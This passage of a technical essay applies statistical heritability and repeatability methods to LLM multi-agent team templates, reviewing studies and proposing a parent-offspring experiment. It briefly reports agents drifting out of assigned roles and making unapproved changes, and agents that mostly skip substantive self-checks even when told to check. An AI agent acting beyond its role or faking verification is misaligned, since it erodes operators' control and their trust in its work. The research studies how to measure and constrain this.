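*Group-Evolving Agents* also treats a group as the unit of evolution, but its agents share experience throughout. They solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best earlier self-evolving method. A higher group score could come from better agents, better use of shared experience or both, and is weak evidence of whether one group's way of working reappears in the next.

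## Which traits survive when the same team is deployed again

In most of the systems described so far, a team or an agent is edited between generations, and in the GPU-programming run a supervisor did so deliberately. In the simplest case, an operator starts the same template a second time without changing its files. Any difference between the two deployments then comes from chance or from something outside the files, such as a new task, a newer version of a tool or a different person giving instructions. A trait that doesn't survive redeployment is unlikely to survive copying and editing.

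### Repeatability and the limit it sets

Repeatability, a trait's variance between templates as a share of the total, is what statisticians call an *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_e)

σ²_T is the variance between the templates' long-run averages, and σ²_e is the variance between runs of the same template. If every run of a template gives the same value, the ICC is 1. If the template is no help in predicting the next run, it is 0.

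An experimenter who runs each template n times can estimate it as

ICC ≈ (MS_T − MS_e) / (MS_T + (n − 1) MS_e)

MS_e is the average variance within templates, and MS_T is n times the variance of the templates' averages. Suppose three templates run twice each. The first checks 30 and 40 per cent of code changes in its two runs, the second 45 and 55 per cent, and the third 60 and 70 per cent. The variance within each pair of runs is 50, so MS_e is 50. The averages are 35, 50 and 65, which have a variance of 225, so MS_T is 2 × 225 = 450. The ICC is then (450 − 50)/(450 + 50) = 0.8. The formula subtracts MS_e because averages of two runs would differ a little by chance even if the templates had identical effects.

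*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for reporting how stable agents' results are. In its repeated runs of two benchmarks, stability varied with task difficulty and model capability.

Repeatability normally limits heritability because chance events in one deployment don't recur in the next. Let a parent's measured value be Z = T + e, where T is its template's long-run average and e is a chance deviation. For its offspring, Z′ = T′ + e′. The two deviations are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance between parent and offspring, but e still adds to the variance among parents. The expected slope is therefore

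h² = cov(T′, T) / (σ²_T + σ²_e) = b × ICC

Here b is cov(T′, T)/σ²_T, the slope from comparing long-run averages. Unedited copies have b = 1, so their expected slope equals the ICC. Editing usually reduces b below 1. With an ICC of 0.8 and a b of 0.5, the expected slope is 0.4.

Offspring can exceed the limit if they inherit lessons that their parents saved during the run, if they work for the same customers, or if editors exaggerate the differences between templates. Averaging n runs of each parent raises the limit to n × ICC/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

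### How much results vary from run to run

The most detailed measurements come from single agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. Each task required the agent to find and operate a specialist model available to it. The researchers varied how much information the agent received, how it used its reasoning, how firmly it was prompted to check its work, its time limit and the size of its base model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task.

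On the three tasks where the specialist outperformed the base model, about 54 per cent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration. That implies a repeatability of roughly 0.46. If teams varied as much from run to run, the parent-offspring slope estimated from single runs could not normally exceed 0.46, though averaging five runs of each parent would raise the limit to about 0.81.

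Results were far less predictable on some tasks than on others. Repeated runs agreed closely when the agent classified DNA sequences, but on the galaxy task more than half of the completed runs scored too low to count as genuine attempts. On a task about RNA structure, 72 per cent of the configurations finished in some of their five runs and ran out of time in others.

The figure of 0.46 also depends on the configurations, which ranged from no help to a full recipe for the task. One company's templates probably differ less from one another, so their repeatability would be lower.

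Average scores over many tasks are much steadier. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, success rates over three complete reruns had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The unevolved team that Hao and colleagues tested averaged 42.7 on a set of software tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 over three runs. Averages can be this steady even though rerunning a team in the AGORA experiments changed the outcome of about a third of the problems, because new successes largely cancel new failures. But repeatability can still be low if the templates' average scores are close together.

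Hao and colleagues also let the same starting team revise itself in three separate runs. The three evolved teams averaged 53.1 on the software tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Their similar scores are only weak evidence that they ended up organised the same way.

### Roles and prompts

The template's files list the roles, so a team deployed from an exact copy starts with the same planner, coder and reviewer. It is less certain that the agents will stay in those roles.

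Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, describe how agents can drift out of role over many turns, even when each message looks reasonable by itself. A verifier may begin to plan, for example, or an agent that carries out orders may change something nobody approved. The paper's system specifies what each role may do and checks every message before it enters the shared conversation. If a message oversteps the role, the agent has to rewrite it. A team with such a checker should keep its roles more consistently from one deployment to the next, because the roles no longer depend only on the agents following their prompts.

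An agent can also stay in its role but do the job badly. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) examines agents that turn their subordinates' reports into a final answer. Depending on the team, the senior agent's duty is to weigh, verify or pass on the reports. The experimenters alter the reports in controlled ways and measure how the senior agent's answer changes. They recommend testing each duty directly instead of assuming that a capable model with clear role instructions will perform it.

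Role problems make up 3.8 per cent of the problems classified in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In 30 cases the system failed to assign roles properly, and in 6 it recorded the wrong role label. The count depends on what developers noticed, and they could miss a senior agent that merges reports without weighing them, because it can still write a fluent answer. We therefore can't read the figure as the rate at which agents abandon their roles. To measure how well roles survive, someone would have to deploy one template many times and count the lapses.

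Prompts are also text in the template, so an exact copy preserves them word for word. Their effect on behaviour depends on their content. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the amount of task information made the largest difference, about 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration. The instruction to check the answer made the smallest difference, about 0.1 times that standard deviation.

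Even the firmest wording, which told agents not to submit an answer unless their own checks were convincing, hardly changed their behaviour. The share of runs in which agents compared their answer with some reference rose from 19 to 22 per cent. In about three quarters of runs, agents checked only the answer's format. Teams built from two templates that differ only in how firmly they demand checking could therefore behave almost alike, even if the wording of each template is copied perfectly. Other habits respond better to instructions. In the negotiation experiments by Chong and colleagues, a few added rules clearly changed how agents bargained.

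### Tools, permissions and protocol

A tool changed the checking habit much more than the prompt did. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution, the share of runs with a reference-based check roughly tripled, whatever the prompt asked for. Calls to the tool itself account for part of the increase, and few real teams could have such a tool because it requires the correct solution. But a test suite offers a weaker check of the same kind, so a team will probably pass on careful habits more reliably if they come from a test suite than if they come from a sentence in a prompt.

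A copy of a team may not include its tools in full, because the template usually contains a tool's name and settings, while the tool itself may be a database or online service that someone else owns. Permissions may be stored in the template, in the software that runs the agents or in the operator's account, so a copy started under another account may lack access to files its parent used. The software can change while the template stays the same, as when Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md. If a person has to approve certain actions, the team's speed depends partly on how quickly that person answers. These points follow from how such systems work, and their effect on repeatability could be large or small.

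The protocol can be written as code or as prompt text. Code that sends every finished change to the reviewer will do so in every deployment of the template. If this step is only an instruction in the coder's prompt, whether the coder follows it depends on the base model and on how busy the run becomes.

Experiments show that protocols affect how groups of agents behave. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), teams without a leader consistently did better on reasoning tasks than hierarchical ones. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of fifty agents with different personas and no task. The agents could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. When the researchers left only the public feed, the agents formed larger cliques and more lasting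 pairs. Moving a copied team to a company with different messaging software could change its habits in a similar way.

### Behavioural traits of base models

Some of an agent's habits come from its base model, regardless of its template. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in public records of agents' runs. They collected 345,667 records and reduced them to a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 *harnesses* (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act).

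The researchers described each run by the agent's actions and by its writing. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, using a published list of actions. The researchers calculated 211 features from these labels, such as how often an agent planned, what it did next, and whether it did so early or late in the run. Word-counting software supplied 107 more features of the agent's writing, such as its use of pronouns. The researchers then estimated how much each task and each harness raised or lowered each feature, and subtracted those effects.

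A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait of the model:

| Test | Requirement | Features left out of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Averages from two random halves of a model's runs correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for the smaller samples | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Models' averages on one task correlate with their averages on another at 0.3 or more, averaged over pairs of tasks | 118 |
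| Differences between models | The ICC, with runs grouped by model, is at least 0.10 | 79 |

Over two fifths of the features failed the first test, which compares a model with itself on the same task. The 79 that passed all three tests largely reflect six underlying traits, which Zhao and colleagues call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful model announces its next move at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

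A feature can pass the ICC threshold of 0.10 even when 90 per cent of its remaining variance lies between runs of the same model, so one run is a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour. For a feature at that threshold, averaging 30 runs raises the repeatability to 3/3.9 = 0.77, which makes the models much easier to tell apart.

These figures are not estimates of the repeatability of team templates, because Zhao and colleagues excluded multi-agent runs and removed the effects of the harness to isolate the model. An operator who copies a template also copies much of the harness, so its effects are part of what the offspring inherit.

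The study also shows that asking agents about themselves is a poor way to measure their traits. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire barely correlated with their behavior. The correlation between the energetic trait and extraversion, which should be close counterparts, was only 0.07.

### Replacing the base model under the same prompts

A template normally includes the name of its base model, not the model itself. A provider often owns the model and can withdraw or update it, so the operator may have to replace it even if she wants an exact copy of the team.

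Changing the base model can have a large effect on a group's behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), 625 agents on a grid played a cooperation game with their neighbours. With the same incentives and grid, cooperation differed markedly between base models. Changing how randomly the models chose their words made little difference. Alisch and colleagues found that the networks in their society stayed broadly similar when the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout, but agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and more lasting partnerships.

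A new model can also change which parts of a template matter. Task information had the largest effect for the open-weight models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, but Claude Sonnet 5 gained more from extra time. A template tuned for one model may therefore work poorly with another. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) presents a method for adapting a prompt from one model to another, such as from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, while trying to preserve the instructions that made it work.

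If a company moves all its teams to one new model, the offspring lose any differences that came from their parents' old models, which lowers the parent-offspring slope if those models varied. The move can also shift every team in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models tend to be more planful (correlation with release date of 0.42) and less energetic (−0.53). Regular upgrades could therefore produce a transmission bias, a steady trend in teams' habits without any selection.

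### What memory carries over

Memory accumulates in logs, databases and past conversations, which an operator may or may not copy. Two people who say they deployed "the same team" may therefore have copied very different things.

Alisch and colleagues tested how much of an agent's behaviour its memory accounts for. They gave ordinary agents the memory of an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and gave the authoritarian persona the memories of ordinary agents. Over twenty pairs, changing either the persona or the memory moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards its donor, and memory had slightly more effect. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so the effects of persona and memory aren't additive. That makes sense, because an agent with an authoritarian persona also writes authoritarian notes.

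The measurement relied on personality tests, which may reveal little about behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues found. But Alisch and colleagues also swapped two agents' memories and conversations before restarting a society, and each agent behaved like its donor from its next turn. The main weakness is that all twenty pairs included the same authoritarian agent. A less extreme memory might have less effect.

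Memory can even pass one base model's habits to another. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, replaced an agent's model partway through a series of linked tasks, such as purchases that had to fit a single budget. The rest of the system stayed the same, and the new model received the record of the old one's work. The researchers measured the shift in each habit as

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

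v_X is the old model's usual value, v_Y is the new model's, and v_X→Y is the new model's value after it has received the old one's record. Suppose that the old model usually writes search queries of ten words and the new one writes four. If the new model writes seven after reading the old one's record, π is 3/6 = 0.5.

When a large Qwen model took over from a small one on the shopping tasks, it mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model likewise picked up the large one's habits. Models usually did worse after inheriting a weaker model's record and better after inheriting a stronger model's. Inherited mistakes can't fully explain this, because the pattern remained in comparisons between records with the same successes and failures.

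Summaries passed on fewer habits than full records did, which helped when the habits were the small model's and hurt when they were the large model's. The large model completed 23.7 per cent of the remaining tasks with the small model's full record and 29.9 per cent with a summary. The small model completed 28.6 per cent with the large model's full record and 14.7 per cent with a summary. An operator who moves an old team to a better model should probably summarise the team's history, even though the full record would make the new team more like the old one.

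### Habits that no file describes

Teams can also settle into habits that nobody wrote down, such as which agent usually gives way in a disagreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied a much simpler habit in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Their study is useful here because they let the habit form many times from the same starting point.

Each population had 24 agents with the same base model and the same prompt. In every round, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from a short list, gaining 100 points if they picked the same name and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered its last five rounds and was not told it belonged to a population. Every population nevertheless ended up with nearly all its agents using the same name.

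The researchers ran 40 populations of each kind, giving them two names to choose from. We can calculate from their counts how often two of the 40 populations settled on the same name. If each name were equally likely to win, about half of all pairs of populations would agree.

| Base model | Names | Populations that chose the commoner name | Pairs of populations that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Q and M | 40 of 40 (M) | 100% |
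| Llama 3.1 70B | Q and M | 40 of 40 (M) | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | Q and M | 36 of 40 (M) | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Q and M | 26 of 40 (M) | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | X and Y | 40 of 40 (X) | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | Alice and Bob | 40 of 40 (Alice) | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | F and J | 24 of 40 (F) | 51% |

Agents with empty memories showed no significant preference between Q and M, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed which name would win. The bias appeared as they gained experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this made M more common, and agents then met it more often. F's 24 wins out of 40, which Ashery and colleagues also count as a collective bias, are well within what a fair coin could produce,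 and so are Claude's 26.

A group trait can therefore reappear in every deployment even if no file mentions it. An operator who copied a Llama 3 population would copy its preference for M without knowing it existed, because the preference comes from the model and the rules of the game. But a trait is heritable only if teams differ in it, as they might if they ran on different models. If half the teams ran on Llama 3.1 and half on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chance of settling on M would be 1 for the Llama teams and 0.65 for the Claude teams. The variance between templates would be 0.031 and the average variance between runs 0.114, which gives a repeatability of only 0.21.

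For F and J, chance seems to decide which name wins, so copying the files would not pass on a population's choice, but copying its memory might. Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent remembered only one name, and in three of the four models that name persisted, whichever it was. Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q soon switched to M. A copied memory can preserve an accidental convention unless the model is biased strongly enough towards another.

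Changing a single member can also change what the whole team does. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents that all used Q, one agent that always chose M switched the rest to M, while switching a population from M to Q took six agents that always chose Q. Editing one agent's prompt could have a similar effect on a team.

These agents had no roles and no work to do, and their models date from 2023 and 2024. Alisch and colleagues built a richer society, with more mixed results. They ran it ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 society-level measures were stable across runs, including how quickly pairs stopped talking. Most stopped quickly, but a few stayed in contact for seven hours or more in a row. Some pairs formed in several runs. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from how sociable each agent was, and pairs that formed in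 at least five were 2.7 times as common.

The personas therefore influenced who became close to whom, but chance still played a large part. The emotions two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact predicted whether they would form a lasting pair, but the similarity of their personalities did not. The repeated pairings were detectable only with the study's main model and set of personas. The stability of the society's overall measures also applies to a single configuration, so repeatability cannot be calculated from it.

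We can only infer what this means for who defers to whom in a working team. If all the agents are identical, nothing in the files favours one over another, so a copy of the team might also have a dominant agent, but a different one. In EvoChamber, which also started with identical agents, a different agent became the main specialist in hard mathematics in each run. In a team with written roles, the prompts give some agents more authority, so the same reviewer may win most arguments in every deployment. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* suggests further research on the influence of leaders.

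### Measured results and inferences

Most of the measured results below come from single agents or from groups without a task, so the last column gives the best available guess about working teams.

| Trait | Does an exact copy of the template include it? | Measured | Inferred for agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Yes, as text | Role problems are 3.8 per cent of the classified problems in open-source systems, which is not a rate of role drift | The list of roles survives; conduct in role varies with the base model and with enforcement |
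| Prompts | Yes | Task information changed single agents' scores a lot; requests to check their work had little effect | Wording survives better than the habits it asks for |
| Tools and permissions | Often only names and settings | A scoring tool roughly tripled reference-based checking by single agents | Habits that depend on a tool survive if the copy has the same tool and access |
| Protocol | Yes, if it is in the files | Limiting agents to a public feed changed who stayed in contact | Protocols in code repeat more reliably than protocols in prompts |
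| Base model | Usually only its name | 79 of 318 features were stable, consistent across tasks and different between models | Teams keep many habits while the model stays the same and may lose them when it changes |
| Memory | Only if the operator copies it | Another agent's memory moved single agents about 60 per cent of the way towards it | A restarted team may lose much of what made a long-running team distinctive |
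| Unwritten habits | Not as text, though the model and prompts may recreate them | Separate populations agreed on a name between 51 and 100 per cent of the time | Some habits return in every copy, and others survive only with the memory |

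## An experiment to measure heritability in agent teams

Running one template repeatedly shows how consistent a team's habits are, but finding out which habits survive copying and editing requires comparing parent teams with their offspring. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a whole population of teams. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

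The experiment runs each of fifty founder templates as a parent team. A fixed rule then turns each founder's files into offspring templates, which run on new tasks. For each trait, regressing the offspring's values on the parents' values gives a slope.

### Founders, traits and offspring

The choice of founders determines which population the result describes. Fifty templates drawn at random from public repositories would give a slope for publicly shared teams, and fifty from one company would probably give a lower one. All founders should start with empty memories and run on the same software.

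The experimenter should define the traits before any team runs, so that a script can measure them from every team's log. For example, to measure the share of messages that pass through a coordinator, the script can find the busiest agent in each run and compute the share of messages that it sends or receives. This is better than looking for an agent named "coordinator", because offspring would then partly inherit the trait by inheriting the name. The share is 1 if every message goes through one agent. If all pairs of agents exchange equally many messages, it is 2/n in a team of n, which is 0.5 for four agents and 0.2 for ten. Team size therefore affects the trait, so the experimenter should either fix the size or also report a slope that adjusts for it.

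The rate of review is the share of submitted changes that an agent other than the writer opened and commented on before submission. Task success is the share of tasks on which the team's work passes tests the team can't see. Every run starts from a clean copy of the code, so no team gets credit for earlier teams' work.

Task success may be harder to inherit than habits. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents develop algorithms for reinforcement learning. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents selected in the same round, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was better than the other parent's, about as often as chance would predict. However, the system had already picked these parents as promising, so their scores probably varied less than those of all the candidates. The proposed experiment avoids this problem by producing offspring from every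 founder.

Each founder gets two offspring templates, an exact copy and an edited copy. For the edited copy, a language model changes the prompt of one randomly chosen role without seeing how the parent performed, so that it can't selectively repair weak teams. The editing instruction should be public. Pilgrim and colleagues printed theirs, which told the model to rewrite a prompt "with variation" and allowed it to add or remove constraints. A third copy, reworded without any intended change, could serve as a zero-dose control like the one Chong and colleagues used.

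Finally, each run gets tasks drawn at random from one pool, so that the effects of a shared setting aren't mistaken for inheritance. Groen Kennisnet's *Simply estimating the heritability*, a page from a textbook on animal breeding, warns about data in which some families live in a better environment than others. *The unpaved road towards efficient selective breeding in insects* (2024) adds that the method assumes parents have no non-genetic influence on their offspring, which is often false for insects. An experimenter can come much closer to meeting this condition with agent teams by clearing the memory and files that a parent team leaves behind.

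Giving every team the same tasks would also prevent families from sharing easy work, but it would measure heritability only on those tasks. Suppose the variance in a trait is 0.04 between templates and 0.06 between runs, with another 0.02 because some templates suit some tasks. If parents and exact copies all face the same tasks, the slope is (0.04 + 0.02)/0.12 = 0.50. If each run has new tasks, the slope is 0.04/0.12 = 0.33, which better predicts how copies will do on future work.

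### The slope and its margin of error

Suppose now that templates suit all tasks equally well. The variance in the rate of review is again 0.04 between templates and 0.06 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With exact copying and one run per team, the expected slope is

h² = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40

This is also the trait's repeatability. If the experimenter averages ten runs of each parent, the variance due to chance falls to 0.006 and the slope rises to 0.04/0.046 = 0.87.

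Both figures are correct, but 0.40 applies when an operator picks parents after a single run, and 0.87 applies when the operator picks them after ten. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heritability* that plant breeders usually work with averages over replicates.

For N pairs of parent and offspring, the standard error of the slope b is

SE = √[(V_O/V_P − b²) / (N − 2)]

V_O and V_P are the variances of the offspring and parent values. With 50 pairs, one run each and equal variances, the standard error is √(0.84/48), or about 0.13. A 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.40 would run from about 0.13 to 0.67, which excludes zero but includes both weak and fairly strong inheritance.

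| Runs averaged per parent | Runs averaged per offspring | Expected slope | Standard error with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

Extra runs of the offspring make the estimate more precise without changing the expected slope, because chance variation in the offspring's results only scatters points above and below the line. Chance variation in the parents' results, however, makes the expected slope flatter.

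Edited offspring of the same founder count as one family. The simplest method is to average their trait values and enter one point per founder, since siblings share a parent and don't provide independent evidence.

Biologists with records over several generations often use a more elaborate method called the animal model, which uses every known relationship in a pedigree. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* compared it with parent-offspring regression in a population of wild animals and found no overall difference in the heritabilities or their standard errors. The simpler regression is therefore a reasonable place to start.

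### Whether the base model is inherited

So far, all the teams run on one base model. Now suppose that the founders run on several models, assigned at random, and that differences between the models add 0.05 to the variance in the rate of review. With exact copies and single runs, the slope depends on which models the offspring get:

| Models | Variance that offspring share with parents | Total variance | Slope |
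|---|---|---|---|
| All teams use the same one | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| They vary, and offspring keep their parent's | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| They vary, and offspring get one at random | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The random draw must include the parent's own model. With five models, excluding it would make offspring differ from their parents more often than they would by chance, and the slope would fall to 0.18.

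More runs don't remove the effect of a shared model. If each parent's value is the average of ten runs on its own model, the slope is 0.94 when offspring keep the model and 0.42 when they don't. The estimate would be very precise but would still combine the effect of the team's organisation with the effect of its model.

Whether the model counts as inherited depends on whether copies of the team keep it. Inside one company, a copied template usually runs on the same model. If the operator selects parents that review 20 percentage points more than average, she should expect their offspring to be about 12 points above average. Much of this comes from the model, but that makes no practical difference to her. If she instead gives the templates to customers who each supply their own model, the offspring should be only about 5 points above average.

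A template includes the choice of base model, so 0.60 is the heritability of the whole template's effect. Someone who wants to know whether teams inherit a habit through their roles, prompts and protocols needs one of the other figures. The experiment can provide both kinds of figure if half of each offspring template's runs use the parent's model and half use a model drawn at random.

A stricter definition by Lei and colleagues leads to the same choice. They argue that most definitions of heritability describe statistical association, although people use the word to mean a cause. Their alternative compares an individual with a hypothetical non-identical twin in exactly the same environment:

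ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / (2 Var(Y(G)))

For teams, Y(G) is the trait that template G would show in a given setting, and Y(G′) is the trait that another template, drawn at random from the same population, would show in that setting. The experimenter still has to decide whether G includes the base model.

This definition counts the fit between a template and its setting as part of heritability. Suppose some templates work better with some models, and this adds 0.03 to the variance, bringing the total to 0.18. If the model belongs to the setting, both templates run on the same model, so ξ is (0.04 + 0.03)/0.18 = 0.39. If models are randomly reassigned, the slope is 0.04/0.18 = 0.22, because a copy on a new model loses the good fit its parent had.

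The figure of 0.39 is based on the assumption that luck in a run affects every template in the same way. If the same lucky event could help one template and hurt another, ξ would be higher. No experiment can test this assumption, because two teams never have exactly the same luck. Lei and colleagues derive an upper limit on ξ from all the variation that the measured part of the setting leaves unexplained. Here that limit is 0.13/0.18 = 0.72.

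### How editing changes the slope

Edits made without regard to the parent's behaviour may raise the rate of review in some offspring and lower it in others. Such edits add variance to the offspring but leave their covariance with the parents unchanged. The slope therefore stays the same while the correlation falls. A rule that pulls every copy halfway towards a house style halves the covariance, and with it the slope. These figures are again for single runs on one base model:

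| Editing rule | Covariance of parent and offspring | Variance of offspring | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random edits with a variance of 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Every team's rate raised by 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Every template moved halfway to a house style | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The exact copies make the other slopes easier to interpret. If the exact copies give a slope of 0.40 and the edited copies give 0.20, editing has preserved half of the differences between templates. Without the exact copies, an experimenter who found a slope of 0.20 couldn't tell whether the editor had made the teams more alike or the runs were noisy.

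When the editor raises every team's rate equally, only the averages change. Comparing the two generations' averages directly is a more reliable way to detect this shift than using the intercept, the height at which the fitted line meets the vertical axis. Groen Kennisnet gives an example in which the height of Arabian horses has a slope of 0.64 on the average height of their parents and an intercept of 0.56. The page takes this intercept as a sign that the parents were taller than their offspring, but a slope below 1 produces a positive intercept even when the two generations are equally tall. If the heights are in metres and both generations average about 1.5, the expected intercept is (1 − 0.64) × 1.5 = 0.54.

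Editing also affects how best to divide a limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs, an experiment could test 50 parent-offspring pairs with ten runs of each team, or 500 pairs with one run of each. With exact copies, the standard error is about 8 per cent of the slope for the 50 pairs and 10 per cent for the 500. With random edits of variance 0.04, it is 18 per cent for the 50 pairs and 12 per cent for the 500. Repeated runs average out luck but not the effect of an unusual edit, so it is better to use more pairs and fewer runs of each team when copies are edited.

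### Replacing one part of a team

Random assignment of tasks and models rules out a shared setting as the cause of the slope, but it doesn't show which part of the template carries the trait. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Machine Zygote*, tackled a similar problem with simulated agents that each have two parents.

Each agent carries a string of 102 numbers for use in reproduction. After small random mutations, a child takes nearly all of its numbers from one parent or the other at random. These numbers direct the growth of a controller for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle. The controller then stays fixed while the program measures six traits, such as speed and how far the vehicle explores, so learning can't affect the results.

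Saad Saoud paired four founders in all 16 combinations, including each founder with itself, and produced 40 offspring from each. Among the 640 offspring, the identity of each parent had a statistically significant effect on five of the six traits. For those five traits, the parents and their interactions accounted for 36 to 53 per cent of the modelled variance. Saad Saoud stresses that these percentages are not heritability estimates, partly because the founders were four deliberately distinct types rather than a sample from a population.

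The stronger test started with 60 offspring of founders A and B. The program remade each one with C in place of A, or with D in place of B. It kept everything else the same, including the mutations, the pattern of which numbers came from which parent, and the random noise during growth. As a control, it kept both parents and drew new mutations. Replacing a parent changed five of the six traits by more than the new mutations did. Compared with the control, replacing A changed the frequency of the vehicle's rhythmic movement by an extra 2.2 standard deviations, and replacing B changed it by an extra 0.9. The gap between A and B probably depends on which founders were involved, since swapping their parental roles made no detectable difference.

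An experimenter could adapt the crossing design to agent teams by combining each of four founders' coder prompts with each of their reviewer prompts. Forty runs of each of the 16 combinations would again make 640. Crossing matters because two prompts may work well only together. Suppose that changes get reviewed 70 per cent of the time when both prompts come from founder P or both from founder Q, and 40 per cent of the time when one comes from each. Each prompt then averages 55 per cent, even though the combinations differ by 30 points.

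For the replacement test, the experimenter would change only the reviewer's prompt in an offspring template and keep the tasks, model and starting code the same. The control would use a paraphrase of the original prompt. The two versions would be less closely matched than in Saad Saoud's simulation, because two conversations diverge as soon as one word differs, even with the same random seed. With 40 runs of each version and a variance between runs of 0.06, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.055 from chance alone. A new prompt would have to change the rate of review by about 11 percentage points, or two standard deviations, for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

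Comparing averages can also miss a change in heritability. When Saad Saoud removed a stage of the growth process, the offspring's average traits did not change detectably, but the parents' share of the variance rose for most traits. An experimenter who adds a rule to every template should therefore estimate the slope again, even if the average rate of review hasn't changed.

### Selecting in both directions

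Selection gives a second estimate, the realised heritability R/S. An experimenter could copy the 25 founders that review most to start a high line and the 25 that review least to start a low line.

Suppose the founders average 0.50 and their rates roughly follow a normal curve. The two groups of parents then average about 0.75 and 0.25. With a slope of 0.40, their offspring average 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing the difference between the offspring groups by the difference between the parent groups gives 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, which matches the regression slope.

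The low line is included to keep transmission bias out of the estimate. If the editor raises every team's rate by 0.05, the two lines average 0.65 and 0.45, and the estimate is still 0.40. With only the high line, an experimenter would divide a rise of 0.15 by 0.25 and get 0.60. The bias cancels only if the editor shifts both lines by the same amount. A third line with randomly chosen parents would average 0.55 and show the size of the bias.

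A single round of selection on the same 50 pairs is less precise than the regression, with a standard error of about 0.16 instead of 0.13, because it ignores differences within each group of parents. But further rounds show whether later generations keep the gain or drift back towards a house style. To estimate heritability over several rounds, the experimenter divides the total response by the sum of the selection differentials.

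Each line needs several replicates. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each whole population as one data point, because its members share ancestors, and gave all three conditions the same sequence of problems. In their neutral populations, the agents in the last round descended on average from only 6.7 of the 20 founders. Two lines can therefore drift apart by chance, so a difference between one high line and one low line proves little after many rounds.

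The two estimates may legitimately differ. For example, a team that already reviews 95 per cent of its changes has little room to improve, so a high line may stop responding to selection while a low line continues to fall. The experimenter should report both lines' responses as well as the combined estimate.

### Teams with several parents, or none on record

An engineer may build one team from the templates of two others. Geneticists estimate heritability from one parent by doubling the slope of the offspring's trait on that parent's trait. This works only if both parents contribute equally, and an engineer doesn't have to combine the two templates equally.

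Suppose offspring teams take three quarters of their reviewing habits from parent P and one quarter from parent Q, and the two parents are unrelated. The slope on the parents' average is still 0.40, so it doesn't reveal the imbalance. A regression with a separate term for each parent gives 0.30 for P and 0.10 for Q. If the engineer records which files came from which parent, the experimenter can test whether the parents' shares of the files match this three-to-one ratio.

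Merged teams can also fall outside the range of their parents. In Saad Saoud's simulation, the offspring of A paired with itself and of B paired with itself set a range of speeds. That range excluded 15 per cent of the offspring of A and B, but only 1.2 per cent of the offspring of the self-pairings. A straight line fitted to the parents' average can't predict such cases, so a merged team needs its own test runs.

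Sometimes nobody knows a team's parents. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) discuss this problem for groups of organisms, where there are many ways to decide which earlier groups count as the parents of a later one. They propose choosing the method that maximises group-level heritability, the resemblance between parent groups and their designated offspring.

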